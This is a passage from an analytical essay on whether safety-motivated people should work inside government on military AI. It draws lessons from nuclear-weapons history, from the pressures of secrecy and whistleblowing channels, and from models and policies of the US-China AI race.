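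Oppenheimer's advice was later used against him. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and held hearings the next spring. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which the commission's lawyer got him to agree that the text he had signed opposed the whole program, not just a crash effort. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, set aside the charge that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb, but held that anyone who gave such advice should have a "genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive weapons. Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower would have failed that test. The commission revoked the clearance in June 1954. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Energy Secretary Granholm (2022) called the process flawed and announced that the government had canceled the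 decision, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

### Joining in the hope of failure

Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war. He had resisted joining for months because he doubted that anyone could get enough uranium in time, according to Physics Today's *Hans in War and Peace*. He objected more seriously to the hydrogen bomb. After Truman announced that the United States would develop it, Bethe led twelve physicists in a public appeal for the country not to use nuclear weapons first.

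Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief advocate, had tried to recruit both Fermi and Bethe. According to a recollection published by Web of Stories, Fermi answered that he hoped the bomb would not work and that he would not work on it himself. But Fermi spent part of the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos, where he and Stanislaw Ulam made calculations that cast serious doubt on Teller's original design.

Bethe began work on the bomb that summer too. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the hearing board that he had mainly hoped to prove the weapon impossible, because that would have given the United States the greatest security. This may be the most ingenious argument for inside work in the nuclear record, because only someone with access to the secret calculations could have made the proof convincing. In early 1951, Teller and Ulam found a design that would probably work.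 Bethe decided that if the weapon was possible, the United States should have it first, and he helped build it.

Hans Bethe later explained that if he had not worked on the bomb, somebody else would have. That had seemed logical, but he sometimes wished he had been more consistent, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*. His presence probably made little difference to the timing. He testified that extra people could not have sped up the work until the new design appeared. In a secret 1952 memorandum, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he also disputed the widespread impression that the program had gone more slowly than was technically feasible. If he was right, the scientists who stayed away in those early months did not delay the bomb either.

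Bethe also kept his clearance and his standing, and they proved useful later, when Eisenhower wanted advice on a test ban.

### Locks and safer warheads

Engineers who worked on the weapons had more success, although some of it took decades. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, led a classified study of how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorization. RAND did much of its research for the Air Force, so he could learn how crews handled the weapons in practice. His recommendations included never letting anyone have access to a weapon alone and fitting the weapons with coded locks. Many weapons had no such lock, and a person who had one of these weapons and knew the procedure could probably use it.

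The lock that engineers developed, called a permissive action link, is a switch inside the weapon that interrupts the arming circuits and blocks the normal arming and firing signals until the crew enters a code. Higher authorities keep the code until they want the weapon used. Early versions were mechanical and used only a few digits. Later ones limit the number of guesses, and designers placed the lock deep enough in the weapon that a thief would find it hard to bypass without wrecking the bomb.

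Iklé had identified the problem, but others got the locks installed. In late 1960, members of Congress visited bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with a single American soldier on guard. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, already had a suitable device. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued for it, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. Some officers feared that a lock might fail or cause delay in a war. Someone would probably have proposed locks without Iklé, since Congress was alarmed and Sandia was already working on them. But Kennedy would have had much less to order without the engineers' working device.

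Even then, the armed forces could resist. The Navy kept these locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until the 1970s, which would have made the codes useless as a safeguard. The Air Force denied this.

A coded lock guards against a thief or a disobedient officer, but it helps much less if an aircraft carrying the weapon catches fire, because heat can damage circuits and send electricity along unplanned paths. Bob Peurifoy, who took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, learned that many older weapons might not be safe in such an accident. In 1968 the Pentagon had set a standard that an accident should have no more than a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion, but the standard applied only to new weapons.

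Sandia responded with a design that had three main parts. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the components that fire the detonators. A "strong link" is a switch in that barrier that lets power through only after receiving a particular pattern of signals, and it is built to survive rough treatment. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to detonate, and it stops working at a lower temperature than the strong link does. In a fire, the weak link should fail and disable the weapon before the strong link fails.

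Peurifoy wanted the older weapons modified or taken off aircraft. In 1974 he got Sandia's management to warn the Atomic Energy Commission in writing. The Air Force preferred to spend its money on other things, and improvements came slowly. In 1980 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons burned for hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The Pentagon took one of the missiles that worried him most off bombers on alert only in 1990, after newspaper reports and pressure from Congress. The journalist Eric Schlosser tells this story in *Command and Control* (2013).

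Peurifoy probably had more counterfactual impact than most of the people in this history. Other engineers at Sandia had found the fault and designed the remedy, but he had enough rank to press the case, and did so for more than fifteen years. Nobody can tell whether he prevented a nuclear explosion, since no accident has ever caused a full one in either an old or a new weapon.

### Advice that presidents were ready to hear

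A few attempts to influence policy may also have worked. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who hold clearances and advise the government. In 1966 one member, Freeman Dyson, heard a well-connected official suggest using a nuclear weapon in Vietnam now and then to keep the enemy guessing. Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two colleagues decided to study the idea. They deliberately left out ethics and asked only whether such weapons would help win the war.

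Their 1967 report concluded that they would not. Troops moving through forest in small groups made poor targets, and replacing the bombing campaign with nuclear weapons would take about 3,000 a year. American forces were crowded into a few large bases, which would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons.

The authors never learned whether the report changed anyone's mind. President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had little wish to use nuclear weapons anyway. When General William Westmoreland began secret planning for their possible use in early 1968, Johnson had it stopped. The report probably did not change the outcome, though it may have made it harder for someone else to revive the idea.

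JASON's other work on Vietnam went worse. In 1966 its members proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect people and trucks coming south, and some hoped it would replace the bombing of North Vietnam. McNamara liked the idea, but the military used the sensors to find targets for more bombing in Laos, while the bombing of the North continued.

Science advisers had a clearer effect on the test ban. In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Until then he had heard about testing largely from Teller and others who opposed a ban. In 1958 a panel under Bethe examined whether the United States could detect secret tests. Experts from both sides of the Cold War also met in Geneva that year and agreed on the outline of a monitoring system. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that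 autumn, and the pause lasted nearly three years.

The scientists had been too optimistic about detecting underground tests. New data showed that these tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and other physicists calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier, and both countries went on testing underground. The Cuban missile crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout also pushed leaders toward a treaty. The advisers gave the presidents more reason to believe that they could detect cheating, but did not create the political will for a treaty.

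Fermi and Rabi had made much the same point about detection in 1949. Bundy argues that presidents rarely get more searching advice on such matters than they demand, and thinks Eisenhower and Kennedy did better than Truman partly because they took up the subject themselves. An adviser can do little to make a president take that interest.

### A campaign in the open

The scientists' most successful political effort began after the war, when they could speak in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let military officers help run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first supported it, but many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos did not. They formed associations, sent people to Washington, briefed members of Congress and talked to reporters.

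The War Department's bill stalled. Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The scientists were not solely responsible, since they had allies in Congress and eventually in the White House, but without the scientists the War Department's bill might well have passed quickly. They had authority because of their inside knowledge and an audience because of the publicity after Hiroshima. In July 1945 Szilard had the same knowledge but no audience, because he could only use channels that Groves controlled.

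Civilian control restrained the weapons programs less than the scientists had hoped. The law kept strict secrecy and gave the armed forces a formal say. McMahon became one of the hydrogen bomb's strongest supporters. The civilian commission built thousands of nuclear weapons and revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

### Whether technical work succeeded more often

Technical safety seems to have the better record. Kennedy ordered the locks and Peurifoy eventually got safer warheads, while the advice against dropping the bomb on Japan and against building the hydrogen bomb failed. But the test ban was a policy success, and Peurifoy had to fight for years over a purely technical fault. As with the rules on military AI, the better explanation may be what each proposal required the government to give up. A lock let the government keep its weapons and gave the president more control over them.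 It may also have made it easier to leave bombs at allied bases. The General Advisory Committee wanted the government to give up a weapon it thought its enemy might build. Peurifoy's proposals were in between, since they threatened no strategy but cost the Air Force money.

This comparison rests on fewer than a dozen cases, and they are not a fair sample. Historians remember Szilard and Oppenheimer partly because they lost so dramatically. Quiet successes are as hard to find here as in military AI, and an engineer who noticed a dangerous fault but gave up after one memo may have left no trace either. People who softened their objections to stay influential, a habit known as the "effectiveness trap", would not appear in the record as failures. The safety work may also look better than it was because there has been no accidental nuclear explosion, which was partly luck, as at Grand Forks.

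Some of the technical success may not carry over to AI. Sandia's engineers had to prevent one well-defined event in a countable number of government-owned weapons. AI software can be copied, can fail in many ways that are hard to list in advance, and changes whenever its developer updates it. Even the AI Manhattan Project that some people propose would have to build on private companies' work. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas is encouraged by the role that expert communities played in nuclear arms control. But he also warns that many military AI systems will be prone to accidents because of their complexity, and that promises of human control will not be enough to prevent them.

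The politics of the locks may carry over better to AI. A permissive action link moved control of a weapon from the crew to the president, and it gave the scientists who designed it no say over when he could use the weapon. Trump's 2026 memorandum similarly gives control over AI systems to the government, not to the companies that build them. Commanders will probably listen to an engineer who offers them a better off switch, but they will be much harder to persuade that the switch should stay with someone who might refuse an order.

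## How secrecy and hierarchy limit dissent

An engineer who cannot persuade a commander can keep arguing or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit. He argued that managers take a complaint more seriously when they believe the person making it might leave. Loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organization, leads people to stay and complain when they would otherwise leave. Too much loyalty weakens their complaints, because managers don't believe they will leave.

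Hirschman also saw why people stay too long in organizations that can do great harm. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, unlike a customer who switches brands and is rid of the old product. The official may therefore stay to try to prevent the worst, and the case for staying seems stronger as the policy gets worse. Safety-motivated people are particularly likely to think this way because they took the job to prevent a disaster.

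In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that limits on leaving can push people to organize and speak up together. He disagrees with theorists who think power comes only from being able to leave easily. Organizing this way is harder for people with security clearances, who may be forbidden to discuss a program even with colleagues down the hall.

### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and then on the National Security Council staff until he left government in 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he tried to explain why officials who doubted the war did so little to stop it. He wrote that an official's most important asset was "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made powerful people listen. Officials lost it if they objected too often, so they gave way on one issue to be heard on the next, where the same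 reasoning applied. The wish to stay effective also kept them from resigning, since outside government they would lose even a small chance of preventing something bad.

Some officials did object, and their colleagues made them comfortable. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let the others feel that they had heard him out, while the war kept escalating. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being his employer's "favorite dove". Hirschman, discussing Thomson's article in his book, added that colleagues can discount a dissenter whose opinion they know in advance,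 and that someone who accepts the role has in effect given up the threat to resign in protest.

Doubters were also useful for calming critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had grave doubts about the war, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for it. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. The Pentagon could easily give a respected AI safety researcher similar work, reassuring other researchers that the military uses AI responsibly.

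Thomson was describing one war from memory, and he conceded that matters might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. He also wrote mostly about people close to the president. A tester at Fort Belvoir has less access to lose, but might still soften a report to get invited to the next review.

### What secrets do to judgment

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, worried about what secrets did to the people who read them. In late 1968 he warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, that he would soon receive "maybe fifteen or twenty" special clearances, according to a passage from Ellsberg's memoir reprinted by Phawker. He said that people with such clearances eventually stop listening to anyone without them. Because they have to lie about what they know, they think mainly about what they want the other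 person to believe. He concluded that they become unable to learn from most people in the world, however experienced those people are (Global Dashboard, *How intelligence clearance turns you into a moron*). Ellsberg had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

If he was right, the habit would be especially harmful in AI. Most experts work at companies and universities, and the field changes from month to month, so an insider who stopped listening to them would soon be out of date.

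In a press interview that the National Security Archive posted online, Ellsberg also explained that so few insiders speak out because they fear for their jobs and clearances, and because being trusted becomes part of who they are after years of proving they can keep secrets. Outside the Beltway's *Daniel Ellsberg Wants More Leaks* accepts this but points out that most people with clearances see very little secret information, and almost none see the kind that Ellsberg saw. His warning to Kissinger therefore probably applies more to senior policy staff and some analysts than to testers, though the fear of losing a clearance applies to all of them.

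### What insiders may know, say and lose

Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments and approve people for each one separately, so a clearance does not let its holder see everything classified at that level. A tester may learn how often a targeting system fails but not where commanders use it, and so may not know whether there is anything to object to.

Anyone approved for compartmented information also agrees to lifelong prepublication review, which means the government reviews anything they write that might touch on that information before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it. Former insiders can still criticize military AI,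 but they have to wait for the government to approve what they write.

The Trump administration may further restrict what federal employees can say. In June 2026 the National Whistleblower Center objected, in *NWC Opposes OPM’s Proposed NDA for Federal Employees* (2026), to a proposed rule that would let agencies make staff sign nondisclosure agreements covering non-public information, even if it is unclassified. The law requires such agreements to state that employees keep their right to report wrongdoing, but some existing ones do not. In August the NSA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, reported that none of the five agreements the agency had written for itself contained the current wording and that four did not mention whistleblower protection, according to Government Executive (2026). Employees keep those rights even if the agreement omits them, but someone who has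 read only the agreement may not know that.

The government can also take a clearance away, and the job usually goes with it. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for such a decision. Later rules forbid revoking a clearance to punish a whistleblower, but the panel that reviews these cases can only recommend a remedy. Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving unwelcome advice, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that the government had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. A memo from the Kissinger years in the CIA's online archive warned that administrations would be tempted to use clearances politically. Its main concern was for younger and middle-ranking people, who could not telephone Kissinger to complain, and most safety-motivated applicants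 would be in the same position.

Job protection has weakened. In early 2026 the administration completed a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff who influence policy. Agencies can dismiss these staff much more easily, and the staff lose the usual right of appeal. By August, Government Executive was looking for clues about which jobs agencies would move into the category next. The rule is more likely to affect someone who drafts AI policy than someone who runs tests. The heads of the CIA and the Pentagon already had wide powers to dismiss intelligence staff in the national interest. People in uniform must also obey lawful orders, and most cannot simply resign.

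### Where to take a concern

A tester in an intelligence agency who finds that managers have hidden a serious fault in an AI system would usually go to a supervisor first. The supervisor can fix a mistake quickly and without publicity, but may have made the mistake and will know who complained.

The tester can go next to the agency's own inspector general or to the Intelligence Community Inspector General, who covers all the intelligence agencies. The latter's office opened 318 complaints and completed 11 investigations in the six months to March 2026, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). Many of the complaints were presumably minor, and the office referred 134 matters to other watchdogs. But its investigators also reported substantial delays in getting information. They are legally entitled to direct access to records, but often have to request them through units close to, or even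 led by, the people under investigation. Inspectors general are also easier to remove than their independence would suggest. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, according to Newhouse's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026).

Employees can also take a serious problem involving classified information, which the law calls an "urgent concern", to Congress. They first file a complaint with the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the Director of National Intelligence has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If not, the employee can still go to the committees, but must first get the director's instructions, through the inspector general, on how to do so securely.

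In May 2025 someone used this procedure to complain about Gabbard herself. Gabbard's office said the inspector general's office found the complaint not credible. The complainant then asked to take it to Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Attorney says Tulsi Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026), but needed instructions from Gabbard to do so. Eight congressional leaders saw a heavily redacted version on February 2, 2026. Three weeks later, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026) that they understood the complainant still had no instructions. Intelligence officials had also cited executive privilege in refusing to show them the report the complaint was based on, which Warner and Himes called unprecedented.

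Gabbard's office denied withholding the complaint. It blamed the delay on a long legal review of classified details and on the government shutdown, according to Newser's *More Emerges on Complaint Against Gabbard*. Even if that is true, the law let the person accused control the next step. A complaint about a faulty AI system would probably threaten the director less and might move faster.

In 2019, by contrast, an intelligence officer's complaint about Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine reached Congress in about six weeks and led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump later fired Michael Atkinson, the inspector general who had found the complaint credible. Nearly seven years after the complaint, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) publicly accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses.

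A more basic limit of these routes for people worried about AI is that the law on urgent concerns excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". If a manager hides a failed test, the tester can probably report it. But if Hegseth's board openly waives the test, the tester's objection probably counts only as a difference of opinion, however dangerous the system is.

### Officials who changed policy

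Outsiders would do worse, as defenders of inside work can point out, because they do not know which systems exist or how they fail. But having the facts does not ensure that anyone acts on them. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports that before the 2026 war with Iran, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Trump that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, and his administration still underestimated the risk. Some insiders may also have stopped offering unwelcome facts. Himes told Reuters in November that intelligence analysts were hesitating to write about controversial subjects (The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*). His account may be partisan, because he is a Democrat whose party was preparing to investigate the administration, but analysts who feared for their jobs would have good reason to hesitate.

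The defenders have better examples. Clark Clifford had supported the Vietnam War before he became defense secretary in March 1968. He asked the military how many more troops it would need and how long victory would take, got no convincing answer, and helped persuade Johnson to limit the bombing and seek talks. He does not deserve all the credit, because public opinion had also turned. Thomson had observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in defending it. Clifford had made few of the earlier decisions, which may be why he could ask such simple questions.

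In March 2004 the deputy attorney general, James Comey, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, and other officials prepared to resign over a secret NSA surveillance program that the Justice Department considered partly unlawful. President George W. Bush agreed to change the program. This is a strong example of Hirschman's argument because the threat to resign was credible and came from several people at once. They were senior lawyers who could meet the president and easily find other work. The NSA stopped collecting Americans' internet records in bulk but resumed within months under a court order, and the public did not learn of the program until late 2005.

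Staff below that level can sometimes go through Congress without making a threat. The Intelligence Community Inspector General says his auditors' discussions with Congress about AI led to several new provisions in the intelligence law for 2026. He was reporting on his own office's success, but the auditors' work is close to what many safety-motivated people hope to do.

### Whether people's values change

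Most accounts of officials absorbing their employer's outlook are anecdotes. Thomson and Ellsberg described what they had seen, and both had turned against the Vietnam War. Few people write memoirs about joining an agency and keeping their values, and those whose values changed without their noticing can't report it.

*Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson et al., 2012) compared young German men who did military service with those who did civilian service. Those who chose the military were less agreeable, meaning less warm and cooperative, before they began. They also became agreeable more slowly, and the difference was still there five years later. *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi et al., 2014) found that police recruits, students and migrants already had values that suited their new surroundings soon after they arrived. There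 were clearer signs of later change among the migrants, whose lives had changed most.

These studies suggest that institutions change people, but that much of the apparent effect comes from who joins. Neither study looked at AI researchers in security agencies. Safety-motivated people may be more at risk than the police recruits, because they join with unusual views that their colleagues will have less reason to share. A clearance that cuts them off from old friends at work could add to the pressure. Still, the effectiveness trap is probably the greater danger, since it can silence people whose values have not changed.

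Before starting, an applicant can write down what would make them leave and save enough to live on for a year. Savings make the threat to leave more believable, at least to the applicant. I know of no study that tests whether such commitments work in secret jobs. A friend who agrees to enforce one cannot ask about classified work, so the conditions for leaving should be ones the applicant can recognize alone, such as a superior changing a test result. A fixed term might also help. Thomson repeated a story in which Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, was asked how to bring peace to the world. He advised bringing to Washington a few able men who believed peace was possible, working them until they no longer believed it, and then replacing them.

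## Whether insiders temper or amplify the AI race

Even advisers who keep their own values can influence officials in ways they didn't intend. Many safety-motivated people fear a race between the United States and China in which each neglects safety to get ahead. Inside government, they might persuade officials to slow down, but explaining how powerful AI could become also gives officials a reason to want it first.

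### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The theory of securitization comes mainly from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set it out in the late 1990s in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a thing they value, such as their country, and asks them to accept an exceptional measure that they would normally reject or at least debate. Until the audience agrees, the speaker has only attempted securitization. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred ordinary politics, because people who believe their survival is at stake stop debating.

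Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made an attempt of this kind in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in a race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The threat he described was that China would get AGI first, and his main audience was Washington. The exceptional measure was a trillion-dollar program to build computing and power capacity, along with a state-led project.

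Washington accepted some of this. Later in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called winning the race "imperative". Aschenbrenner may not have caused either, and some officials wanted the race without sharing his belief that AGI was imminent. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called that idea "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

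Later scholars added that securitization happens through routine office work too, without dramatic speeches. An analyst who ranks American models against Chinese ones every month may spread the idea of a race as much as an essayist does.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

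A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each have a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Enmity is 1, so a team gets nothing from its rival's success. Both teams start at complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent, a gain of about 0.01 when a safe win is worth 1. The cut also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so both teams cut. As safety falls, a win is worth less, and the teams stop at a safety of 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal. The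 chance of disaster is then 50 percent.

With enmity at 0.5, a team's first cut to safety would gain it only 0.005, no more than it would lose, so both teams stay fully safe. With enmity at 0.75, both settle at a safety level of about 0.67. In general, *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *s* is safety, *μ* is the top of the capability range, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. Adding a third team to the example with enmity 1 would lower safety to about 0.33.

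One result counts against trying to calm officials by informing them. If each team knows exactly how capable both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent at enmity 1, and from zero to about 42 percent at enmity 0.5. A leader who knows the other team is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that there is only one prize and that only the winner's safety matters. Each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, which is false if careful testing also helps a team build things that work. The teams cannot make agreements or inspect each other. They also understand the danger perfectly, which real officials may not. That last assumption makes the model more worrying, since the model implies that even officials who believed every warning about loss of control would cut corners if they feared a rival's success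 enough.

### What an adviser might tell officials

The argument that insiders temper the race starts from the claim that officials misjudge their rivals. They may think that China is about to build AGI when its government mostly wants AI in factories and hospitals. An insider with access to the intelligence could correct this. The insider could also explain that an AI system that escaped control in either country would threaten both, and could work on limited agreements about such shared dangers. In the model's terms, the insider would lower enmity or show officials that fewer teams are racing than they thought.

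Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, has tried to temper the race, though he did so after leaving government. In Foreign Affairs (2019), he argued that the real danger was that countries that believed they were in a race would "rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", not that any country would fall behind. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised a similar concern in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual one, asked what the research community should do about both, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

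Critics think that safety-motivated people amplify the AI race, even when they mean well. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the "spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations". An adviser may argue for caution by saying that advanced AI could overpower any army, but a defense official may conclude that the United States should own such AI.

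The official's conclusion needs more premises than it seems to. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* begins with the premise that AI could give one superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly enough of a lead to dominate the world. The official also has to assume that the rival is trying to get this advantage, that the winner could control what it had built, and that the winner would use it well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt several of these premises. They point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States, and that China might attack before the monopoly was complete. An adviser could go through all this in an hour, but in two minutes might get only as far as the first premise.

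Ambition also pushes people to frame their requests as part of a race. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. An adviser who wants money to protect AI models from theft will naturally talk about Chinese theft, which is a real threat. But if the adviser justifies every request this way, officials will come to see AI safety as part of competing with China. This is a milder form of the effectiveness trap, since the adviser never has to say anything false.

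### The 2021 commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study how AI could strengthen American security. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from industry. The commissioners wrote in their 2021 report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." According to Transformer, they recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

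The report that encouraged the race also urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. American officials later did both, with some success in Beijing. This commitment is one of the few limits on the race.

Very little of either can be credited to safety-motivated people. Jason Matheny, one of the fifteen commissioners, had studied existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The others were mostly technology executives, academics and former officials, and Schmidt hardly needed Matheny to persuade him that AI mattered for competition with China.

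### The chip controls

The export controls of October 7, 2022 are a better test of influence, because reporters have traced who worked on them. The rules stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted sales of the machines that make such chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them a "genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Two institutions outside government did the most to develop the idea: Schmidt's commission and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny then led. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three and Matheny had joined the Biden administration.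 Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to work together.

The AI safety movement helped by funding CSET through Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that is now called Coefficient Giving. But working at CSET does not make someone safety-motivated, and of these people, only Matheny's earlier work clearly shows that motivation. The first Trump administration had also set a precedent by using an obscure rule to stop foreign factories from supplying the Chinese company Huawei with chips made using American technology. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed the plan, and Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China, though he wanted the chip controls kept narrow. Some controls would probably have come without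 anyone from the safety movement, but CSET's researchers seem to have affected how early they came and how well they fitted the industry.

It is harder to say whether the controls tempered the race. In the version of the model where everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5 gives safety of 0.4, and doubling the lead gives 0.8. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make AI safe. But if the controls double both the lead and the enmity, safety stays at 0.4.

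The controls probably increased hostility between the two countries. China restricted exports of minerals that American industry needs, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes an "action-reaction dynamic". The controls also may not have widened America's lead by much. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the policy "largely a failure since day one" and argues that it hurt American companies. China's best models were only six months behind America's in late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, but it blamed weak enforcement. Chinese companies had smuggled chips, rented them in foreign data centers and copied American models on an industrial scale. If that is right, better controls would have produced a longer lead.

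For a lead to help, the leader must also use it to improve safety. In the model, the leader always does, because it gains nothing from going faster than it must. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead this way.

The controls were soon loosened. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell some restricted chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and he later allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the August decision angered Washington's national security experts, who had lost much of their access. By then the administration had sharply cut the National Security Council staff, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was dealing directly with the president. A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime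 with no physicists", The Wire China reports.

### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with technical knowledge to work in Washington. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start. It was too new in 2022 to have had much part in the original chip controls. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, think tanks and departments including Defense. The program has continued despite the controversy over it, and was recruiting in the summer of 2026 for its 2027 group. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni.

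Critics object that a donor with strong views about AI is paying the people who help write the rules. In 2023 some feared that the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention from present harms toward distant catastrophes. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, focuses on China. It reports that one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls" and that another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

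Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets hosts direct fellows' work. Someone who knows the fellows socially said their views vary widely and some are skeptical of export controls.

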